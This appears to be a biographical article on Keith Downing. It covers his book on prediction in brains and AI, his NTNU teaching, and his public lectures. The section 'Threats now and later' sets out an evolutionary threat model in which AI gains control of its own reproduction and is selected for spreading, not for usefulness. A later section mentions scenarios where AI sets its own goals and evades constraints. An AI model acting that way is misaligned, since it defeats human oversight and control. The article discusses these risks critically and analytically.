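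The book's argument starts from the delays in any nervous system. Downing (2024), in slides on *Gradient Expectations*, describes an animal that senses the world in state X and acts on what it sensed. If the world changes slowly, it is still in state X when the action takes effect. But if the animal moves quickly, its surroundings have changed to state Y by then, and an action suited to X may kill it, so it has to act on a prediction of Y. For example, if sensing and moving together take 0.2 seconds, an object approaching at 20 metres a second comes 4 metres closer before the animal responds.

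His example is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva but later attaches itself to one spot and digests much of its own brain. *Exploring Neural Mechanisms for Prediction* (Downing, 2011) quotes the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, who drew the same connection: "You only need a brain if you move". Downing's later slides also quote the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that the core task of all brains is to regulate the body, ideally by meeting its needs before they arise. If so, movement may not be the whole explanation, because prediction would be useful even to an animal at rest.

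### Present plus gradient

A gradient is how much one quantity changes when another changes. If the other quantity is time, the gradient gives a very simple prediction:

next value = present value + gradient

If a sensor reads 4 and then 5, the gradient is 1 and the predicted next reading is 6. If the actual reading is 5.5, the error is 5.5 − 6, or −0.5.

Bacteria use gradients without neurons. A bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration of a food chemical is rising, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It responds to changes in concentration because its receptors gradually adjust to a constant level, which then stops affecting its movement. As the bacterium swims, it experiences differences in concentration between places as changes over time, so it can detect the gradient with receptors at a single point on its body.

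A few neurons can do the same calculation. In one arrangement, neuron A excites an output neuron directly and also excites neuron B, which inhibits the output neuron after a short delay. The output neuron then receives A's present signal minus its earlier one. With readings of 4 and then 5, it receives 5 − 4 = 1, which is the gradient. Downing describes two other ways to get this result. In one of them, which guides the movements of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, a neuron becomes less responsive to a steady input.

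Downing calls gradients "amazingly accurate" predictors, which is fair for quantities that change smoothly over short periods, but they do badly with noise. If a reading flickers between 4 and 5, extrapolating from the gradient predicts 6 after every rise, while the average, 4.5, is always within 0.5 of the reading. Downing therefore treats averages as a second basic tool of prediction. Neurons are well suited to computing them because they add up signals over time and gradually lose the total.

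### Control and prediction

Engineers had combined the same ingredients long before in the PID controller, a standard device for keeping something such as a room's temperature at a target. "PID" stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller sets its output from the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing:

u = kₚe + k_d(Δe/Δt) + kᵢΣe

Here u is the output, such as the power of a heater, and e is the error, the goal minus the present state. The three k's are constants that determine how much each term counts. Downing writes his general formula for prediction in nearly the same form:

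E = k_g(G − S) + k_g(Δ(G − S)/Δt) + kₐΣwⱼ(G − Sⱼ)

G is the goal, S is the present state, and E is the expected gap between them at the next step. Sⱼ is the state j steps ago, and wⱼ is the weight of that state in the average.

Suppose a room should be at 20 °C and readings a minute apart are 14 °C and 16 °C. The gap was 6 degrees and is now 4, so it is changing by −2 degrees a minute. If the constants in the first two terms are 1 and the last term is left out, both formulas give 4 − 2 = 2. The controller therefore sets the heater to 2 units. In the predictor, the result means the room will be 2 degrees short of the goal in a minute, at 18 °C.

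Since the two calculations are so similar, Downing proposes that prediction could have arisen through the reuse of neural circuits that evolved for control, rather than evolving separately. The formulas show that such reuse would need little new circuitry, but they are not evidence that it happened.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston also linked prediction to control, by proposing that brains minimize a quantity called free energy. It can be written as how surprising the sensory input is, plus how far the brain's estimate of the input's causes differs from the best estimate its model of the world allows. The brain can reduce free energy through perception, which improves the estimate, or through action, which changes the input. For example, a person who expects a warm room and finds it cold can reduce the prediction error by revising the expectation or turning on the heating.

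### Sending only the errors

Predictive coding compares predictions with reality throughout a network. Higher layers predict the activity of lower ones, and only the prediction errors travel upward. In the sensor example, the higher layer sends down a prediction of 6, and the lower layer compares it with the actual 5.5 and sends up the error, −0.5.

The idea grew out of work on efficiency. In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that much of what the senses receive is redundant, because neighbouring points and moments tend to be alike. Srinivasan and colleagues introduced the term "predictive coding" in 1982, and Rao and Ballard built a layered model of predictive coding in the brain's cortex in 1999. The cortex's wiring suits such a model, since an area that sends signals forward to another usually receives connections back.

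Prediction also addresses one of Downing's earlier complaints about backpropagation, that it needs the correct output for every example. When the task is to predict what comes next, the next observation is the correct output. Downing (2025), in *Prediction in Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a line of text. Each group of words is an input and the word after it is the correct answer, so one sentence yields several training examples without anyone having to label them.

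### Long-distance and local learning

His other objection to backpropagation is that information has to travel a long way. The gradient that backpropagation computes for each weight is a kind of prediction. If the gradient is 0.2, raising the weight by 0.1 should raise the error by about 0.02, so the program lowers the weight.

Calculating this gradient requires information from distant parts of the network. For example, if three connections in a chain have weights of 0.5, 2 and 3, and each multiplies its input by its weight, an input of 1 produces an output of 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 × 2 × 3 = 0.06, so the correct adjustment to the first weight depends on the other two. A connection in the brain has no obvious way to get such values from connections many layers away, so Downing considers backpropagation biologically implausible.

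Energy-based networks avoid this problem by minimizing a different quantity. Their "energy" measures how much the activity of connected units conflicts with the connections between them. For a single connection with weight W between units a and b, whose activities are Xₐ and X_b, it is:

E = −XₐX_bW

If the weight is positive, energy is low when both units are active together and high when their activities have opposite signs. The gradient of the energy with respect to the weight is:

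∂E/∂W = −XₐX_b

To reduce the energy, the network changes the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, by an amount that depends on a learning rate, λ:

ΔW = −λ(∂E/∂W) = λXₐX_b

This is Hebbian learning, which needs no information from distant connections. With activities of 0.8 and 0.5, a weight of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, to 0.24, and the energy falls from −0.08 to −0.096. If the second activity were −0.5, the weight would drop by 0.04.

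Used alone, the rule would keep strengthening connections between units that are often active together, even if this didn't improve the network's predictions. The Boltzmann machine, an energy-based network from the 1980s, corrects this by alternating between two phases. In the "wake" phase it learns from real data. In the "sleep" phase it generates patterns, which Downing regards as predictions, and applies the rule in reverse. If the product of two units' activities averages 0.4 with real data and 0.3 in the generated patterns, a learning rate of 0.1 increases the weight between them by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.3), or 0.01. Learning stops when the averages for the generated patterns match those for the data.

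In a predictive-coding network, the local signal is the prediction error. Suppose a higher unit has an activity of 0.8 and its prediction, made through a weight of 7.5, is 6. The actual value is 5.5, so the error is −0.5. Multiplying the error by the activity and a learning rate of 0.1 gives a weight change of −0.04. The new weight of 7.46 makes the next prediction 5.968, slightly closer to 5.5.

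Rewards can guide local learning as well. In temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, a program predicts the total future reward from each state and corrects the prediction when it reaches the next one:

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

V(S) is the reward predicted from the old state, V(S′) is the reward predicted from the new one, R is any reward received in between, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. If the old prediction was 5, the new one is 6, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, then δ is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, and the program raises the old prediction. Downing compares this to the basal ganglia, where dopamine-releasing neurons receive excitatory signals for the reward and the new prediction, and a delayed inhibitory signal for the old one. This is the same arrangement as the small circuit that calculates a gradient, but here the gradient is that of a prediction. The dopamine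 could then adjust Hebbian learning over a wide area without long-distance gradients.

### How well the local methods work

The biological case for local learning is strong, but backpropagation has the better record in engineering. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* says that backpropagation trains large language models and essentially every other powerful modern network, and that "nothing else even comes close". Downing himself credits long-distance gradients with AI's recent success.

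Downing's main evidence that local methods could compete with backpropagation is a series of papers from 2017 to 2021 by Rafal Bogacz and colleagues, who replaced its long-distance gradients with local prediction errors. Downing calls the resulting networks' ability to classify examples "respectable." This shows that a network can learn a useful task without sending gradients across all its layers, but not that the method can match backpropagation in systems as large as today's language models. The biological argument also doesn't settle what engineers should use, since a computer can easily move information between distant parts of a network even if a brain can't.

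Downing also wants local rules because he hopes to evolve predictive networks whose wiring can vary freely. He doesn't want to choose one design in advance, because the brain contains many different designs for prediction. The building blocks would be gradients, averages, inhibition and comparisons between signals. In the book, he calls such tri-adaptive networks POE, for phylogenetic, ontogenetic and epigenetic.

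Downing's own design, D'Arcy, extends a model by van Ooyen and colleagues in which neurons grow or retract their branches depending on how active they are. Evolution sets where each group of neurons is located, how fast it responds, what limits its growth, and whether it excites or inhibits others. Development and learning overlap, each with its own critical period. D'Arcy also draws on two theories of competition in the brain. In Gerald Edelman's neural Darwinism, experience selects among groups of neurons, and in Terrence Deacon's displacement theory, growing regions compete for connections. In his 2024 slides, Downing presents evolving predictive networks in such a system as a goal and gives no results for D'Arcy on a prediction task.

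The publisher quotes endorsements from two researchers whose fields the book draws on. Andy Clark, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, writes that the book "explains the buzz about brains as engines of prediction". Downing had cited Clark's writing on cognitive incrementalism since his early papers on prediction. Josh Bongard of the University of Vermont, who co-authored the 2017 study of evolving robot bodies, praises the way the book connects deep learning with mathematics, neuroscience and evolutionary biology. These endorsements are publicity, so they are weaker evidence of the book's reception than independent reviews would be.

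## Teaching, university roles and public lectures on AI, 1996–2026

While he worked on his two books, Downing taught AI to students and explained it to audiences outside the university. His courses remained closely tied to programming. His public lectures shifted from AI's capabilities to its possible effects on users.

### Courses

At NTNU, Downing first taught programming and LISP, a language that AI researchers long favoured, and later taught evolutionary computation and neural networks. In 2005 he taught an advanced AI course, for which he had an office in Östersund, Sweden, in addition to his office in Trondheim. Downing (2005), in *DTAD20*, promised "hands-on experience" with machine learning and reasoning under uncertainty, and expected students to write most of the programs themselves.

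By January 2020, Downing's own list, *Keith Downing's Courses*, included AI programming, deep learning, occasional machine-learning lectures and a seminar on mathematical cognition at Oberlin College. His staff profile, NTNU's *Keith L. Downing*, adds introductory AI and cognitive architectures, and describes his share of a course as ranging from a few lectures to all of it. NTNU's *IDI's Artificial Intelligence(AI) Courses* lists him for only one course, AI Programming, and lists colleagues for cognitive architectures and for bio-inspired AI, his own field.

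In AI Programming, students write classic AI algorithms and use them as modules in larger systems. NTNU's official course description, *IT3105*, lists simulated soccer, Texas Hold'em poker and robot navigation as possible tasks. At one time, six equally weighted pieces of work made up the grade. A later version has a single pass/fail project component.

Downing also uses poker in general lectures to illustrate two ways to build an AI system. In the 2024 talk *AI & I*, Downing describes a top-down program that follows rules taken from experts, such as when to call a raise and when to hide a strong hand. A bottom-up program instead deals out the unknown cards thousands of times and counts how often its player wins. If the player wins 620 of 1,000 deals, the program estimates a 62 per cent chance of winning and bets accordingly.

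Board games show why sampling is useful. In *Artificial Intelligence for Real People*, Downing puts the number of possible positions at 5 × 10²⁰ for draughts, 10⁵⁰ for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, against 7.5 × 10¹⁸ grains of sand on Earth. No program can examine them all. A program can look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions by rules of thumb, such as how safe the king is in chess, but Go doesn't have good rules of this kind. Monte Carlo tree search instead plays many games through to the end from the present position and uses the results to choose a move. It picks moves in these trial games using a strategy that it can improve as results come in.

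NTNU's *IT3105 Instructor's Web Page* (2026) lists this method as one of the course's four main topics, along with gradient descent, reinforcement learning and neural networks. Students complete two projects, demonstrating the first live and explaining the second in an educational video. The lecturer and coordinator is now Massimiliano Ruocco.

### Roles at NTNU

NTNU's *Data and artificial intelligence*, a staff page that was online in 2025, lists Downing as head of the computer science department's research unit for data and AI (DART). The unit works on databases, information retrieval, and logical, probabilistic and biologically inspired AI. The page gives no dates for his term, so it is unclear whether he still heads the unit in 2026. On his homepage, *Keith Downing*, which lists his office hours for spring 2024, he also describes himself as "associated with" the Norwegian Open AI Lab,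 which is based at NTNU.

Downing also supervises master's students. His NTNU page for them, *Info for AI and Big Data Students*, recommends seven 2023 videos on AI and its future. Two feature Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against technology that exploits people's attention. Harris also appears repeatedly in Downing's slides.

Demand for public talks rises whenever AI is in the news. In NTNU's *lecture policy*, Downing explains that he enjoys speaking to audiences from labour organizations to energy companies because the talks make him think about issues outside his daily work. A decent lecture takes him three to five days to prepare, so he offers a fixed set instead of writing a new one for each group. The Open AI Lab met the same demand by training students to give introductory talks in Norwegian, which have reached about 200 people, according to NTNU.

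### Suggestions that make people alike

In 2014 Downing published a feature article, "Vi blir neppe robotenes slaver" ("We will hardly become the robots' slaves"), in the newspaper *Aftenposten*. The next year he contributed to a programme on AI in the television science series *Schrødingers katt*. By the early 2020s he was warning that people would let AI do their thinking and become more alike as a result.

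He set out this worry in a talk called "Stupidity Emerging", a play on the title of his first book. NTNU's *Webinar series* doesn't date the talk, but its place in the list suggests 2022, probably before the release of ChatGPT. The talk was about software that recommends products, videos and news, and it relied on the distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Most people use System 1 to recall 7 × 8 and System 2 to work out 23 × 36.

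Downing argues that most of what AI shows people online appeals to System 1, because advertisers benefit when customers react rather than reflect. Many suggestions are also based on the choices of other people "like you", which draws users into homogeneous groups. Downing adds in *A Perspective on AI* that such groups are easier to predict, influence and control.

Suppose ten customers each choose a different book from a list of ten. A shop that guesses one customer's choice will be right one time in ten. If its recommendations lead seven customers to the same book, it can guess that book and be right seven times in ten. The shop's predictions have improved even though it has learned nothing new about what its customers like.

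Downing also studied the subject in a 2023 Artificial Life paper on conformity and influence among simulated online agents. His lectures argue that suggestions make people behave alike, and that people who behave alike are easier to predict. The second claim is almost true by definition, but the first needs measurement, and the slides offer only familiar examples, such as GPS directions, YouTube recommendations and automatic sentence completion. Downing also calls System 1 the "reptilian" brain, which is a loose metaphor, since System 1 covers reading a stop sign and remembering the multiplication table. NTNU's abstract for the talk describes the argument as based on the writings of technology experts and "designed to be provocative".

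His remedies include ad blockers, services that charge a subscription instead of selling advertising, and reading real books. He also wants AI to encourage variety by exploring what a person might like, a change he calls "technically trivial". If he is right, the obstacle is commercial, because the companies that would have to make it earn money from predictable users.

### Threats now and later

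On 1 March 2024 Downing opened a revived series of AI seminars at NTNU with "The Ascent of AI: From Toys to Tools to Terror". About 90 people attended in person or online, according to the Norwegian Open AI Lab's *Seminars*. Downing's slides, *The Ascent of AI*, list six short-term threats: civil discord, chaos in financial markets, reckless release of AI, its subtle influence on behaviour, job disruption, and widespread cognitive decline. The two long-term threats are runaway intelligence and robotic takeover. According to NTNU's abstract, none of the dangers "can be fully debunked", though some "stretch the imagination".

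Downing uses the term "reckless release" for the way competition pushes people to give AI too much independence too early. An army that waits for a human to approve each shot will be slower than an enemy that doesn't, so both sides have a reason to take the human out of the decision. Technology companies rush chatbots to market for similar reasons. In finance, where trading programs make many decisions a second, he cites the sudden market crashes of 2010 and 2015, and a fake image of the Pentagon on fire that set off a wave of selling in May 2023.

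Downing credits the older idea of runaway intelligence to Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. The idea is that better hardware and algorithms produce more capable machines, which help design still better ones. Once AI designs AI, progress no longer depends on human ability, and humans become "2nd class intellects".

His account of robotic takeover owes more to his own field. It applies the theory of evolution to AI technology itself:

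1. Evolution requires reproduction with inheritance, variation, and an environment in which some variants survive better than others.
2. AI technology already evolves in this sense, but humans control its reproduction and variation. A system survives if it serves human goals within human constraints. This is artificial selection, as in the breeding of dogs.
3. AI might one day control its own reproduction and variation, in an environment shaped by the goals and values of AI.
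4. Selection would then favour the systems that were best at surviving and reproducing, whether or not they were useful to people. AI would be evolving by natural selection, like a species.

Downing had worked with artificial selection in TRIDAP, where he set the target, and with natural selection in the Guild model, where he set no target.

Downing names three places where humans can keep control of AI. The first is goals, which people must define properly and build into AI safely, while preventing it from developing conflicting goals of its own. The second is reproduction, or "birth control", which depends on who controls the resources AI needs to reproduce. An animal's brain and body reproduce together, but software and hardware can spread separately, and he thinks humans control the hardware well and the software less well. The third is the environment. People often choose new AI products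 because they work with the technology they already have. As more of that technology becomes AI, AI has more influence over which new systems survive, even though humans still make the choices.

A serious objection is that software, unlike an animal, can copy itself exactly. If an AI with harmless goals controlled its own reproduction, it could check each copy for errors and pass those goals on unchanged. This would prevent the drift towards survival that Downing fears.

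Selection can work on differences that already exist between systems, even if every copy is perfect. Many developers build AI systems, and some systems may be more likely to spread than others. If one system doubles its numbers every month and another never copies itself, after ten months there will be 1,024 copies of the first and one of the second. This supports Downing's view of the direction selection would take. It doesn't show that AI is likely to gain such control, and the copies would need computers to run on, which he thinks is where human control is strongest.

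### Common sense from prediction

Downing calls common sense the "primary deficiency" of most AI systems, and *AI & I* compares three attempts to supply it. In the 1980s, researchers tried to write it down as logic. The largest such project, CYC, took more than 2,000 person-years and produced over 24 million axioms, with what he calls "very limited success". He groups qualitative reasoning, the field of his doctorate, with these efforts. In the 1990s, artificial-life researchers hoped that simple agents would acquire common sense through experience of the world. In the 2020s, large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, began to show it, though no one had set out to teach it. Downing concludes that common sense "appears to have emerged from prediction".

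His evidence is a set of exchanges with ChatGPT 3.5. In one, he describes riding a bicycle over potholes in long trousers, with no chain guard and a vial of nitroglycerine in his backpack, and asks what the dangers are. The reply includes the risks that the jolts could set off the nitroglycerine and that the trousers could catch in the chain. It also includes the risk that friction between the trousers and the bicycle could ignite the vial, even though the vial is in the backpack. In another exchange, he asks for the next three words of a sentence, and after one correct answer the program repeatedly gives only one or two.

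These examples support the word "appears". They also don't show how much prediction contributed, because the models learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who already had common sense. Downing puts two question marks after "Emergent Understanding" on one slide. In *Artificial Intelligence for Real People*, he argues that the most successful systems work almost entirely by System 1. Without an understanding of first principles, they can produce anything that fits the statistical patterns in their data, such as a picture of a man with six fingers.

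Downing took up the question again in a public lecture in Tromsø on 19 June 2025, announced in UiT's *Prediction at the Core of both Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the slides, he asks whether prediction is the foundation of emergent intelligence and whether it can lead to a single AI that equals humans at most tasks. He doesn't answer either question, and he describes modern AI systems as "very specific and brittle", each very good at only a few things.

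"Specific" was already a poor description of ChatGPT. In the same slides, it predicts what a newly released prisoner might do when passing an unattended jewellery shop. In Downing's other examples, it invents games and gives advice in Norwegian about polluted soil around a mine. His example of mathematical creativity was AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves school competition problems. AI has advanced a long way in mathematics since then. In October 2026, the Norwegian Open AI Lab held a seminar on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

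### Training without people

AlphaGeometry also illustrates a fear that Downing raised in Tromsø. Hard geometry proofs often need a construction, an extra line or point that the problem doesn't mention. To learn where to add one, a language model needs millions of examples, far more than people could write. The system makes its own by working backwards:

1. It draws a random figure. In Downing's example, two lines from a point P cut a circle, one at A and B and the other at C and D. The system also joins A to D and B to C.
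2. A logic program deduces everything that follows from the figure, including the fact that PA × PB = PC × PD. If PA is 3, PB is 8 and PC is 4, then PD must be 6.
3. The system picks this fact as the conclusion to prove. The lines AD and BC are needed for the proof but do not appear in the conclusion, so they become the constructions that the model must learn to suggest.

Game-playing programs had changed in a similar way. AlphaGo first learned from records of expert human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. A later program, MuZero, wasn't given the rules. Downing writes that "all this bootstrapping is booting humans out of the loop".

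He presents this as the latest stage in a long decline of the human role in AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, people supplied the rules that AI systems followed. In the 1990s, the systems learned rules from examples that people had labelled, and later they began to generate the examples too. People now mainly set the goals and constraints, and in his "feared scenarios" AI sets its own goals and gets around the constraints. Going from generating data to setting goals is a large step, however. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers still chose its goal, which was to win at Go.

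Self-generated data can also contain errors. Downing warns that AI systems now train on text and images made by other AI systems. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and in geometry, the logic program guarantees that each conclusion follows. Nothing comparable checks the text and images on the web, so errors can pass from one system to the next.

### Work and thought

In *Finding Work (Arming Yourself) in the AI Revolution* (2025), Downing sorts jobs by whether the work is physical or mental and whether it is repetitive or creative.

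| | Repetitive | Creative |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Factory assembly, driving, cleaning | Skilled crafts, construction, mechanical repair |
| Mental | Accounting, travel planning, help centres | Architecture, fiction, software design |

He advises learning to use AI and developing creativity, empathy or skill at complex physical work. People whose jobs disappeared in the past could retrain, but machines can now be retrained too, and faster than people.

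He leaves the overall effect on employment open. Cheaper services may attract more customers and create new jobs, but improved AI may take those jobs too. He quotes a 2023 McKinsey Global Institute forecast for the United States in which some fields gain 9.9 million and 2.8 million jobs by 2030 and others lose 6 million, a net gain of 6.7 million. He opens the talk with layoffs in the technology sector, though by his figures these fell from 653 people a day in 2024 to 495 in 2025.

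Downing worries more about what happens to people who stop exercising their minds. He quotes Laura Preston, who stepped in for a property company's chatbot when it failed and came to feel that it was training her "to think like a bot". He also retells a story about the economist Milton Friedman, who saw labourers digging with shovels instead of machines. When Friedman learned that the project was meant to create jobs, he asked why they weren't using spoons. Downing says people must avoid "becoming spoons", by which he means being kept in work that a machine does better. He would rather have AI that solves problems with people and helps them learn than AI that does the whole job alone.

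*Artificial Intelligence, Real Consequences*, a talk that NTNU announced without giving a year, covers the same subjects. It traces the histories of work, finance, attention and human thought, and AI's part in each. The abstract calls their future course "very uncertain" and says individuals can still affect it if they keep a healthy relationship with the online world.
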